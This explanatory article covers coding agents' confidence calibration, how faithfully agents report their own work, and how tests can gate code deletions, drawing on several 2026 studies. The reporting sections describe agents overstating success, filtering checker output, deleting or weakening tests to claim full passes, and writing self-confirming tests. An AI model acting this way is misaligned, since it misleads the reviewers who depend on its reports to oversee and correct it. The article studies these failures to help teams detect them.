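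These predictions had the lowest calibration errors in the study, at 0.19 for both GPT after 75% of the steps and Claude after half of them. The AUROCs at those points were 0.53 and 0.52, respectively. The average prediction had moved closer to the average success rate, as in the example where every cleanup gets 40%, but the agents were no better at recognising failures. Gemini was an exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work, though its average prediction was still 67% at the last check.

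### Why a plausible patch may mislead a reviewer

Agents tended to discriminate better before the work than after it, despite having less information. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 0.09 across models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch anchors the agent's judgement. An agent has to think about what makes the task difficult when there is no patch, but once there is one, it can check whether the code looks reasonable instead, and code from a capable model nearly always does.

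One task required adding a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on an exact name inside the underlying browser engine, which the agent could not look up. After seeing a tidy patch that filled in a name, the agent raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. The name was still uncertain, though nothing in the patch indicated this.

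Something similar could easily happen with deletions. Before an agent deletes `build_tax_report`, the obvious question is what might call the function. After the deletion, the reviewer sees a clean diff and a program that still compiles, but neither adds any information about whether the scheduler calls the function.

The evidence for anchoring is only suggestive. None of the differences between the two reviews is statistically significant on its own. Seeing the patch also did not generally raise confidence. GPT's average prediction rose by three points, while Gemini's and Claude's fell. If anchoring is the cause, it mainly made good and bad patches look more alike.

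Using a model from another company as the reviewer does not clearly fix overconfidence. In a comparison on 25 tasks, GPT's average confidence was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Both models were overconfident about both sets of patches. When GPT judged Gemini's patches, its AUROC was 0.39, which is worse than chance, but 25 tasks are too few to support a strong conclusion.

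### Asking for bugs

For every model, asking the reviewing agent to find problems lowered its confidence. The share of failed patches rated 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. The average cost of a review rose from $0.23 to $0.52 because the agent took nearly twice as many steps.

One patch for the Open Library website was supposed to make a new book identifier appear in the site's output. It added the identifier to the list of fields the site fetches from its search index. The ordinary reviewer noted that this matched how the site handles other identifiers, and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further and found that the function that builds the output would omit the new field. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

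A reviewer can become less confident without judging patches any better. When most patches fail, subtracting 12 points from every rating lowers calibration error but leaves the ranking of the patches unchanged. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared the drop in confidence on good patches with the drop on bad ones.

| Fall in average confidence | Patches that passed | Patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
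| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT lowered its ratings for good and bad patches alike. Gemini and Claude lowered theirs more for the bad patches, as one would expect if they had found real faults, but these differences could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

In a cleanup, the equivalent request would be to look for anything that might still need the deleted code. That seems worth the extra effort, mainly because a person can check a reported caller, while a lower confidence score alone gives them nothing to check.

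### What rescaling changes

Platt scaling corrects overconfidence without asking the model anything new. It takes past predictions whose outcomes somebody knows, and fits a curve that converts each stated confidence *p* into a corrected one:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*wp* + *b*)</sup>)

Fitting *w* and *b* cut GPT's calibration error in the ordinary review from 0.42 to 0.01. When GPT looked for bugs instead, its error was 0.30.

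As long as *w* is positive, the correction keeps changes in the same order of confidence, so AUROC cannot change. GPT's was 0.58 both before and after the correction. If confidence has almost no connection with success, the fit makes *w* small, and every corrected prediction is close to the average success rate. Kaddour and colleagues do not report fitting the curve on separate tasks, so the error might be somewhat higher on new ones.

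*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) used token probability as the confidence score, fitting the rescaling curve on some programs and testing it on others. For the model CodeLlama on a set of basic Python problems, rescaling improved the Brier score from 0.459 to 0.248. Always stating CodeLlama's average success rate of 46% would also have given 0.248. The skill score, which measures improvement over that baseline, was 0.001 after rescaling, so the rescaled scores were calibrated but almost useless for finding bad programs.

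Fitting separate curves to different kinds of task can change the order of predictions, because it adds information about which kinds the model gets wrong more often. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, grouped similar edits and fitted a curve to each group. This gave better calibration than a single curve, especially for edits in response to reviewers' comments. They report the settings that gave the best calibration, so the results may overstate how well the method works. A team with enough past changes could reasonably rescale confidence separately for feature flags, private functions and code that a framework calls.

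### Token probability and what a program does

Rathnasuriya and Yang tested 17 existing confidence signals, including token probability, variation among samples and ratings by a language model, on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On two benchmarks of short Python functions, the best signal for each combination of model and benchmark had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70. The best signal differed between combinations, so nobody could have picked it in advance. Ratings by a language model scored only 0.51 to 0.63.

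Token probability measures how expected a piece of text is, given the text before it, so it can be high even for a program that behaves incorrectly when run. Rathnasuriya and Yang give an example of a program that should compare every pair of elements in a list. The correct version does this, while an incorrect version compares only neighbouring elements. Both use loops that are common in the training data, so every token in either version is unsurprising, and the model gave the two versions similar average probabilities.

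Training contributes to overconfidence. A model learns to predict the next token in existing text, and this objective doesn't penalize confidence in a program that fails. Later training to follow instructions can make the overconfidence worse. In the model OpenCoder, it raised average confidence in failing programs from 0.87 to 0.92 without any clear change in discrimination.

Averaging token probabilities hides most of whatever signal they carry about correctness. Suppose a model gives 199 of an edit's 200 tokens a probability of 0.97, but gives 0.30 to the token that determines which branch of a feature flag survives. The average is still 0.967. In the experiments, CodeLlama's average confidence on one benchmark was 0.962 for correct programs and 0.956 for incorrect ones.

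On BigCodeBench, a harder benchmark that uses many software libraries, CodeLlama and QwenCoder were more confident in the programs that failed than in those that worked. None of the 114 programs in which CodeLlama was most confident worked, although about seven of a random 114 would have. Selecting confident programs helped in other cases, such as the basic Python problems, where QwenCoder's success rate was 66% overall and 80% among the most confident quarter of its programs. A confidence threshold that works for one model or kind of task may therefore fail for another.

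Letting the models decline did not help either. Rathnasuriya and Yang told them to write code only if they were more than 95% confident and otherwise to answer "I don't know". In one task, OpenCoder had to write a program that tests whether a number is the difference of two squares, but it wrote one that tests for a sum of two squares.

The experiments cover small models that write one short function without tools. A coding agent can run its program and notice an error, which might make its confidence more informative. Deletion adds a difficulty, however, because the text of an edit that removes `build_tax_report` is highly predictable once the agent has found no callers. If the agent never opened the scheduler's configuration file, that file does not affect the token probabilities.

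### Evidence that uncertainty can predict errors

Other studies have found stronger signals, mostly by comparing how several programs behave or by looking at individual parts of an edit. In *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, Sharma and David (2025) had a model solve each contest problem five times, then grouped solutions that behave alike using symbolic execution, which analyses a program for many inputs at once. If all five solutions behave the same way, uncertainty counts as low, even if their text differs.

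For GPT-3.5, the correlation between this uncertainty and the share of tests passed was about −0.5 on easy, medium and hard problems. The correlation between token probability and tests passed was at most 0.17. Sharma and David also used uncertainty to decide which solutions to accept, and 81% of the decisions were right. The paper puts wrong acceptances at 0.01% in one place and 0.02% in another, but the other figures in the same table imply 1% to 2%.

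Agreement also predicts correctness for newer models. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) tested four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, on similar contest problems. Agreement among ten solutions had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.80, and the paper's own method did better with a tenth of the compute.

Agreement is least useful when all the samples make the same mistake. Five runs that search only the main repository will all wrongly conclude that `build_tax_report` has no callers. The samples are more informative if each has to search a different place, such as the logs, configuration files or version history.

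Lin, Liu and colleagues suggest measuring a model's confidence in a code edit by its least probable token instead of an average over tokens, because most of an edit copies existing code. They tested 14 open models. For bug fixes, the confidence gap between correct and incorrect edits was 0.13 to 0.26 with the least probable token, but only 0.01 to 0.03 for most models with averages. The least probable token also ranked bug fixes and security fixes better. Averages gave the better ranking for edits that answer reviewers' comments. These comments often allow several good solutions, so a low probability may only mean that the model had a choice. In a deletion, an improbable token near the boundary of the removed code might reflect real doubt about where to stop, though nobody seems to have tested this.

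Gros and Devanbu trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input, to predict which lines of a program would need changes. To label those lines, they had stronger models repair each failing program with as few edits as possible. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for individual lines, compared with 0.55 to 0.61 for token probability. Some of these results were for code written by GPT-4o, which they assessed with a probe on a separate model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

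The probes did worse on unfamiliar code. When Gros and Devanbu left one dataset out of training and tested on it, AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.78. On functions from real GitHub projects, it was 0.57 to 0.66. Asking GPT-4o about each line gave 0.75 on the combined data, almost as high as the probes scored on it. Rathnasuriya and Yang also found differences between the activations for passing and failing programs, but did not build a predictor from them.

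An agent can achieve a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks, even if it doesn't recognise bad attempts. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) examines these abilities separately in a 7-billion-parameter agent trained on household tasks, text games and online shopping. Training used the Brier score to reward the agent for confidence close to the eventual outcome, and AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Part of that gain was superficial, since the number of steps taken and the length of the output predicted success about as well in two of the three settings. The agent could predict from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

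Knowing which tasks were hard is useful to a reviewer with 50 unrelated changes to inspect, but it does not help a reviewer choose between five versions of the same cleanup.

### Newer agents and deletion decisions

No published study appears to compare the stated confidence of late-2026 coding agents with their success on programming tasks. The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested are about a year old, and newer ones solve far more tasks. A higher success rate would reduce overconfidence even if the predictions stayed the same, but it would not necessarily improve discrimination. Research on agents in general gives little reason to assume the problem has gone away. Lin, Lan and colleagues tested four models and found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the number of steps taken so far. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in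 LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence was useful for ranking but consistently too high.

No one seems to have measured agents' confidence in deletion decisions. The nearest work, *The Order Is the Guarantee* (2026), has a model propose deletions and uses tests to decide whether to accept them. Results on bug fixes may not apply to deletions, because a failed bug fix often contains a visible mistake, whereas the evidence against a deletion may be in a file the agent has not read.

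A team could fill this gap with its private test set. For each item, it would ask the agent how likely it is that something still needs the code, then use AUROC to measure how well the answers separate live items from removable ones. It should ask separately how likely the finished change is to be correct. A few hundred items would be sensible because the intervals were wide with 100 tasks.

### Using confidence to order review

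Even modest discrimination helps a reviewer decide what to check first. In the example of ten cleanups, a reviewer with time for five would start with those at 60% and find four of the six faulty ones. Five chosen at random would contain three on average. The benefit would be smaller for agents with an AUROC near 0.55. A low confidence score is only a reason to review a cleanup sooner.

Using high confidence to skip review is much riskier. A team that merged the five cleanups with 90% confidence unread would merge two faulty ones. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, only about 20% of the patches that Gemini rated with nearly 100% confidence were correct. High confidence is also no evidence that the agent ran the checks it reports.

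A team should calculate expected harm from how often the agent has been right at a given confidence level, rather than from the confidence it states. If a 95% confidence claim is taken at face value, deleting `build_tax_report` makes sense when a wrong deletion would do less than 19 times as much harm as a missed one. If the team's records show that only 70% of claims made at that confidence are right, the limit falls to 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3 times. To estimate that rate, the team needs enough past deletions, including some where a mistake would have been noticed.

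Those records go out of date when the model changes. Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend measuring discrimination again after each update, because training can change both how confident the agent is and how it ranks its judgements by confidence. The records also depend on the kind of work. An agent that has mostly removed stale feature flags may have a good record at 95% confidence, but that is weak evidence about its judgements on functions that other repositories call by name.

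## Checking an agent's report against what it did

A coding agent usually ends its work with a short report of what it changed and what it checked. Reviewers who cannot inspect every change closely often rely on that report to decide whether to accept the work. Most of its statements describe events that left a record, so a reviewer can check them one by one, which is not possible with a confidence score.

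### Splitting a report into claims

A claim is checkable if some record could show that it is false. The reviewer needs to know which code each claim refers to, which version of that code, and under what conditions the claim is supposed to hold. The command log records what the agent ran, in what order and with what output. The final files show what the agent delivered. Rerunning the commands in a clean copy of those files shows whether a reported result still holds.

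Suppose an agent that can read only the main repository deletes `build_tax_report`, the function that a scheduler calls once a quarter. Its log, shortened, looks like this:

```
1. search main repository for "build_tax_report": 1 match (definition)
2. delete build_tax_report and format_rate from reports.py
3. run all tests: 212 passed
4. delete round_cents from invoices.py
```

The agent then reports: "I removed `build_tax_report` and its helper `format_rate`. All 212 tests pass. No references to `build_tax_report` remain. I removed only unused code." A reviewer compares the files before and after the deletion, searches them, and reruns the tests.

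| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent removed both functions | Neither is in the final files | Supported |
| All 212 tests pass | They passed at step 3, but one fails in the fresh run | Contradicted |
| No references remain in the main repository | A search of the final files finds none | Supported |
| No references remain anywhere else | The log contains no search of other repositories | Unchecked |
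| The agent removed only unused code | It also deleted `round_cents`, which the invoice code still calls | Contradicted |

The log shows 212 tests passing at step 3, but the deletion at step 4 made that result out of date. The reviewer also had to split the claim about references into a checked part and an unchecked part, because the agent had searched only one repository. The unchecked part should not be treated as probably true. The claim is in fact false, because the scheduler's configuration file contains the function's name, but nothing the reviewer has examined shows this. The agent should have reported that the tests passed before the last deletion and that its search covered only the main repository.

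Reviewers should read a command's full output, because the agent may have filtered it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that kept only the line giving the number of files a code checker had examined. The agent reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error and showed that the same line can appear even when there are errors.

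The fresh run should include the original tests, in case the agent changed them. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly failed to repair a test, removed it, and then reported a 100% pass rate. In another test, the agent replaced a check that a value equals 5 with one that accepts almost any value. A cleanup may properly remove tests along with the code they cover, so the reviewer should look at each missing test individually.

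### False claims in everyday work

Yang and colleagues studied unfaithful reports, in which an agent makes false or unsupported claims about its own work. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and started from episodes collected for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In that study, a language model identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.6% of them, and this share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, even though corrections became less frequent overall.

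Yang and colleagues took 1,221 of the misreporting episodes and kept those in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error, which left 395 claims. The records were good enough to establish what had gone wrong for 339 of them.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" but had pushed its changes to the wrong repository |
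| Misreported observations | 13.3% | It counted 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | It blamed one audio component for a silence without testing that component separately |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check was for an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fit two categories. Agents that overstated their success had often done real work. The one that pushed to the wrong repository had merged the changes correctly and passed 225 tests. In 110 of the claims that overstated success, the agent overlooked something unfinished. In 71, it promised behaviour under conditions that the code did not handle, and in 56, it treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. An agent would make this last error if it concluded that nothing needs a function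 because a search found no matches.

These percentages cover only problems that a user noticed and an agent admitted, so they don't give an overall rate of false reports. They exclude, for example, any wrong deletion that nobody noticed. Yang and colleagues therefore also checked 435 reports from a random sample of sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.2%).

They caution that this figure is not an estimate for the whole collection, partly because they took only one report per session and could not resolve every claim. It also doesn't measure how often the code was faulty, since a single inaccurate detail was enough to count against a report, such as describing a list with a "Load more" button as having infinite scroll. According to *SWE-chat* (2026), 85% of the sessions in the collection's first release came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent,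 so the results may not hold for other agents.

### Automating the check

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to check reports much as the reviewer did above. It receives a report and the records of the work that preceded it, extracts the report's claims, and uses the four categories to check each one against the records. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

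| | Unfaithful claims caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% |

Checking a report claim by claim evidently helps, although FaithDetector still missed about one in eight unfaithful claims. Its accuracy might be lower on other data, because members of the team that designed it also made the annotations it was scored against. They acknowledge that FaithDetector and the annotations may share errors.

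FaithDetector reads records and does not rerun anything. It could detect that an agent had edited a file after its last test run, but it could not determine whether the tests still pass. It also could not find a caller in a repository that the agent never opened.

### Completion claims on long and short tasks

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build new agents from written requirements, extend existing ones, and improve their benchmark scores. For the building and improvement tasks, they compared each agent's final report with the log, the delivered files and the feedback the agent had received. They did not count a report as false merely because the product later failed hidden tests.

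| Task | Final reports | Claimed completion | Contradicted by the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 42 | 23 | 6 |
| Improvement | 19 | 17 | 3 |

All nine contradicted reports were among the 40 that claimed completion, a rate of 22.5%. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. Such reports tend to contain fewer claims that could be contradicted, but a reviewer with little time should still start with the reports that claim everything is finished.

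In four of the six contradicted building reports, the agent said its code worked but had never run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The invented agent made the same mistake when it deleted `round_cents` after its last test run. In another case, Qwen3.6 described its web-research agent as complete and validated just after a judge had given both practice cases 5 out of 100.

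*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) found that false completion claims were much rarer in its tests of 14 configurations, each a model paired with the software that runs it as an agent. Every task had a small repository, a one-line instruction, a shortcut that looked finished, and a hidden check. Over 12 runs each, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. Codex and Gemini CLI each did this twice.

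Parikh also compared final messages with command logs, looking for agents that claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and reported almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in 5 of 18 runs and Claude Code in 2, while most configurations never did.

Differences in task design could explain the gap between the two studies. In Parikh's small repositories, an agent can easily check the whole job before it reports. In AgentSWE, an agent could spend eight hours on a building task and submit ten versions, which gives it more chances to lose track of which version it tested. The building tasks were also so hard that the delivered agents scored an average of 11 out of 100. Harder tasks create more opportunities for false claims, because an agent can falsely report completion only if it hasn't finished.

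The studies also counted different things. Parikh used fixed rules to look for a few specific mismatches, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for any contradiction between a report and the records. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, a configuration with no false reports in only 12 runs could still produce them up to 25% of the time, though the low total across all 14 configurations makes a rate that high unlikely for most of them.

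Nobody seems to have tested the same agents on short and long versions of one task, which would show how much task length matters. Removing a single feature flag resembles Parikh's tasks, while a RepoClean cleanup across many files is closer to AgentSWE's.

In some of Parikh's runs, the user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. Codex went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction in all six of its replies, whereas Claude Code never did this. If a developer wrongly insists that a function is unused, some agents may therefore delete it and leave the contrary evidence out of their reports.

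### Tests that confirm the agent's own mistake

An agent can truthfully report that it tested its change and still provide little evidence, if it wrote the test itself. In the RepoClean run that Yuan and colleagues describe, Kimi K3 deleted a required method and then tested only that the method was gone. The equivalent test for `build_tax_report` would be:

```python
def test_cleanup():
    assert not hasattr(reports, "build_tax_report")
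```

This test passes after any deletion of the function, right or wrong. A better test would check something that the deletion could break:

```python
def test_scheduled_jobs():
    for name in load_schedule():
        assert hasattr(reports, name)
```

The agent would have to know about the schedule to write the second test, and if it had known, it would probably have kept the function.

*VerifierBench* (2026) calls this problem "confirmatory self-testing". In that study, agents wrote programs to judge solutions to coding tasks, and some of the programs imposed requirements that the tasks did not contain. For eight of 16 such programs, the agent had tested only solutions that already met the unjustified requirement, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the error.

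Agents' tests can also be too weak to detect much. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that processes email. All three of its checks pass even if the function does nothing and returns 0.

Mocks, which are simple stand-ins for parts of a program, can also hide failures. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents added mocks in 36% of their commits to tests, compared with 26% for other authors. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a plugin started in 19 milliseconds in a test with a mock client. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally, but the plugin hung on the next attempt.

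### How often passing self-tests are wrong

*Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined the tests that agents chose to run on their own patches, including tests already in the repository. Of the runs that passed such a test, 25% to 34% had a patch that failed the hidden tests. For the model Qwen3.6-27B, 72% of patches were correct when the agent had run the file that held the hidden tests, and 60% when it had run only its own script. The 60% figure is imprecise because it comes from about 45 runs.

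Self-tests were even less informative in *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Ten agents each extended software features in stages, and hidden tests checked the new behaviour after each stage.

| Agent's last test | Share of stages that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| Passed | 52.7% |
| Failed | 45.2% |
| Passed, but the previous stage had failed | 24.5% |
| All stages, whatever the result | 50.4% |

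Work that passed the agent's own tests was only about two percentage points more likely to be correct than average. This is partly because agents missed errors from earlier stages in about 95% of the stages that followed a failure.

But the hidden tests also failed in 239 stages that did not come right after a failure, even though the agent had tested every requirement and its tests had passed. In 54% of these stages, the cause was wrong logic or a misread specification. The researchers looked closely at 60 of them and found that the agent could have worked out the right result every time. The specifications stated or implied it in 46, and the starting code did in the other 14.

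These appear to be the closest available measurements of how often agents build their own mistaken assumptions into their tests. They do not separate tests that expected a wrong result from tests that missed the failing case, and none of them covers deletions.

Agents also often disregarded failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent stated that the failure was unrelated or had existed before. The agent had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages. A reviewer can usually settle such a claim by running the test on the code from before the change.

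A team can also ask the agent to decide what the right result is before it looks at what its code returns. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a prompt for this and warns that wrong patches most often pass review because the reviewer takes the expected answer from the current code. For a deletion, the agent could, before editing anything, list the behaviour it must preserve.

### Whether an independent reviewer does better

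A reviewer that did not write the change may not share its author's assumptions. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a program, and either the same model or another reviewed it. The reviewer could rewrite the program but not run it. The table shows the share of programs that passed the hidden tests.

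| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered more than its independence. GPT-5.5 improved its own programs by 13 percentage points but made Claude's worse. Its revisions of Claude's programs failed on 13 problems that Claude had solved without review, and solved only three that Claude had not.

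A different model may find errors that the original model misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by fresh sessions of the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may simply reflect GPT-5.4's ability. The comparison is also less secure because Song had no raw output from the same-model reviews.

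Reviewers with tools also miss many errors. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches that other agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed their benchmark's tests, but the researchers classified 55 of them as wrong based on stricter tests and their own recheck. The reviewers could read the repository and write and run tests, but they did not see the messages of the agent that wrote each patch.

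| Wrong patches accepted | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

Across all effort settings, the models rejected correct patches in 27 of 315 reviews, so a rejection was usually worth investigating. An acceptance was weak evidence that a patch was right. The true miss rate is uncertain because, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original issue may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checks. Without those 32, the results do not establish that more effort helps.

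None of these experiments focused on deletions. For `build_tax_report`, a reviewer's access to the other repositories would matter more than its independence. It should search those repositories first to find out whether the claim marked "unchecked" is true.

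## Using tests to accept or reject a deletion

A team can also let tests decide whether each deletion stays. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the test suite on the unchanged code and confirm that it passes.
2. Delete one unit, such as a function or a branch.
3. Build the program.
4. Run the suite on a fresh copy of the files.
5. Repeat any test whose result varies from run to run.
6. Keep the deletion if the suite passes, and otherwise restore the code.

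Without a test run before the deletion, nobody can tell whether a later failure comes from the deletion. Deleting one unit at a time makes failures easier to trace. If ten functions are deleted together and a test fails, someone still has to find out which function the test needed. Functions that call only each other count as one unit. The tests run in a fresh copy of the code because a leftover build file may still contain the deleted code, and the tests could then pass by running it.

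Unstable tests can lead to rejecting safe deletions or accepting wrong ones. If timing makes a test fail in one run out of ten, relying on a single run means rejecting 10% of safe deletions. Rerunning the test until it passes is no better, because if a wrong deletion makes the test fail half the time, three attempts will include at least one pass in seven cases out of eight. It is safer to run the test equally often with and without the deleted code and compare the failure rates.

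### Code that no test runs

If no test runs a piece of code, the suite will usually still pass after the code is deleted, even if the program needs it. A compiler may catch a reference to a deleted name, but Python looks up most names only when it runs the line that uses them.

Much code has no tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) ran projects' existing tests on code from agents' merged pull requests. The tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents had added or changed in Java, but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of those lines. Older code may be better tested, since developers have had more time to write tests for it, but code that looks unused is probably less tested than the rest of a project.

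Error handling had especially few tests. Tests never ran 81% of the new Python lines in blocks that catch errors, even counting the agents' own tests. An old fallback is often such a block, so an agent can delete one that looks obsolete and the test suite may still pass.

Tests can also block a safe deletion. Dead code may have its own tests, which fail when the code is removed. Those tests then have to be deleted too, which is legitimate but is also the easiest way to hide a wrong deletion. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of six Java programs, done before coding agents existed, which found that developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually because the code under test was gone.

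Agents do not seem to delete tests more readily than people. Milanese and colleagues compared 18,375 merged pull requests that involved agents with 95,759 that showed no sign of one, all from 391 Java projects. For changes of similar size in the same project, the odds of deleting tests were 0.51 to 0.77 times as high when an agent was involved. Dipongkor and colleagues found 82 deleted tests and 31 added ones in a group of agents' Java pull requests, but they chose that group because its test changes did not improve coverage. Both results cover only merged pull requests, so they omit any test deletions that led reviewers to reject a pull request.

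A person should approve the removal of any original test that fails. A test that calls the deleted function directly may exist only to test that function. If a test reaches the function through other code, that code is a caller, and the agent has to show that the caller is obsolete too.

### Breaking the code on purpose

Line coverage is the share of executable lines that at least one test runs. If a candidate for deletion has zero coverage, a passing test suite is almost no evidence that deleting it is safe. Higher coverage is not enough, because a test can run a line without checking what it does. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur describe a test that builds a neural network and counts its layers of one type. The test passes even if an edit has changed the filter size in another layer. Mocks can also hide a deletion, because a test may run the caller with a stand-in for the deleted function.

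Mutation testing checks whether tests detect faults. A tool makes a small change to the program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, and runs the test suite on the altered version, called a mutant. If every test still passes, either the tests cannot detect the change or the change does not affect the program's behaviour.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used mutants, which are plausible but wrong patches, to strengthen the tests of SWE-bench Verified. A language model first wrote extra tests, which rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Adding tests for lines that the suite had missed raised this only to 198. The model then wrote mutants that passed the tests, and added tests to reject them. This raised the number to 251, so most of the improvement over the first set of tests came from looking for undetected faults.

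A deletion is itself a kind of mutant. When the suite passes without a line, someone doing mutation testing suspects that a test is missing, while someone cleaning up code concludes that the line is unnecessary. A second experiment can help decide between these explanations. Consider this function:

```python
def total(values):
    if not values:
        return 0
    return sum(values)
```

The condition looks redundant because Python's `sum` already returns 0 for an empty list. Before deleting the condition, the agent can replace `return 0` with a line that stops the program with an error and run the tests.

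| With the error inserted | With the condition deleted | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Tests pass | Tests pass | No test detects a fault here, so the deletion may be wrong |
| A test fails | Tests pass | A test reaches this code, and its checks also pass without it |
| A test fails | A test fails | The code has a tested use, or a test written only for it |

If the suite includes a test with an empty list, the result is the one in the middle row, which is evidence for the deletion, but only for the inputs tested. If another part of the program sometimes passes `None`, Python's marker for a missing value, the original function returns 0 and the shortened one crashes.

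Inserting an error at the start of a function shows whether any test runs it. Deleting the whole function normally shows the same thing, because a test that calls it will usually fail. If the tests pass after the deletion, that usually means only that no test called the function. How strongly this supports the deletion depends on whether the tests run the code that could call the function.

The team can check whether the test suite would catch a harmful deletion by temporarily deleting something similar that it knows is needed. If the candidate for deletion is one of 30 plugins that a program loads by name, the team can delete a plugin that customers use every day. If the suite still passes, it cannot detect a missing plugin, so a pass after deleting the candidate is very little evidence that the candidate is unneeded.

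### What a passing suite is worth

The value of a pass depends on how many proposed deletions are safe and how many unsafe ones the suite rejects. Let *s* be the share that are safe and *r* the share of unsafe deletions that the suite rejects. If it never rejects a safe deletion, then

P(safe | pass) = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*)).

Suppose an agent proposes 100 deletions, of which 80 are safe, and the test suite rejects 60% of the unsafe ones. All 80 safe deletions pass, along with 8 of the 20 unsafe ones. About 91% of the passing deletions (80 of 88) are therefore safe, and a team that accepts 50 of them can expect about 4.5 to be unsafe. The next table adds other cases.

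| Unsafe deletions rejected | Safe after a pass, if 80% of proposals are safe | Bad deletions in 50 accepted | Safe after a pass, if 50% of proposals are safe | Bad deletions in 50 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 10 | 50% | 25 |
| 60% | 91% | 4.5 | 71% | 14.3 |
| 90% | 98% | 1.2 | 91% | 4.5 |

A test suite that rejects 90% of unsafe deletions leaves the same share of unsafe deletions among a careless agent's accepted proposals as a suite that rejects 60% leaves among a careful agent's. Rejecting safe deletions makes that share slightly larger. Suppose the careful agent proposes 80 safe and 20 unsafe deletions, and the 60% suite also rejects a quarter of the safe ones because the deleted code had its own tests. Then 60 safe and 8 unsafe deletions would pass, and 88% of the accepted deletions would be safe, compared with 91% if the suite rejected no safe ones.

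If 80% of proposed deletions are safe and the test suite catches 60% of the unsafe ones, accepting a deletion that passes makes sense when a wrong deletion would do less than 10 times as much harm as rejecting a safe one. If the suite catches 90%, the limit rises to 40 times.

An average rejection rate can be misleading for a single deletion. Suppose two thirds of unsafe deletions affect well-tested code, where the test suite rejects 90% of them, and the rest affect code that no test runs, where it rejects none. The suite then rejects 60% of unsafe deletions overall. If 80% of proposed deletions are safe in each group, a pass raises the probability that a deletion is safe to 98% for well-tested code but leaves it at 80% for untested code. The team should therefore send deletions of untested code to a reviewer even when the suite passes.

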